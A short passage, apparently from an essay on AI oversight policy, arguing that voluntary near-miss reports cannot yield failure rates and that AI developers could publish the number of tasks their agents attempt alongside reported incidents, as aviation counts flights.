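Near-miss reports would not provide failure rates either. NASA warns that the reports it collects cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. Airlines and regulators can calculate accident rates because they separately count flights and flight hours. AI developers could do something similar by publishing the number of tasks their agents attempt alongside the incidents they report. They should already have that number for their internal tests.
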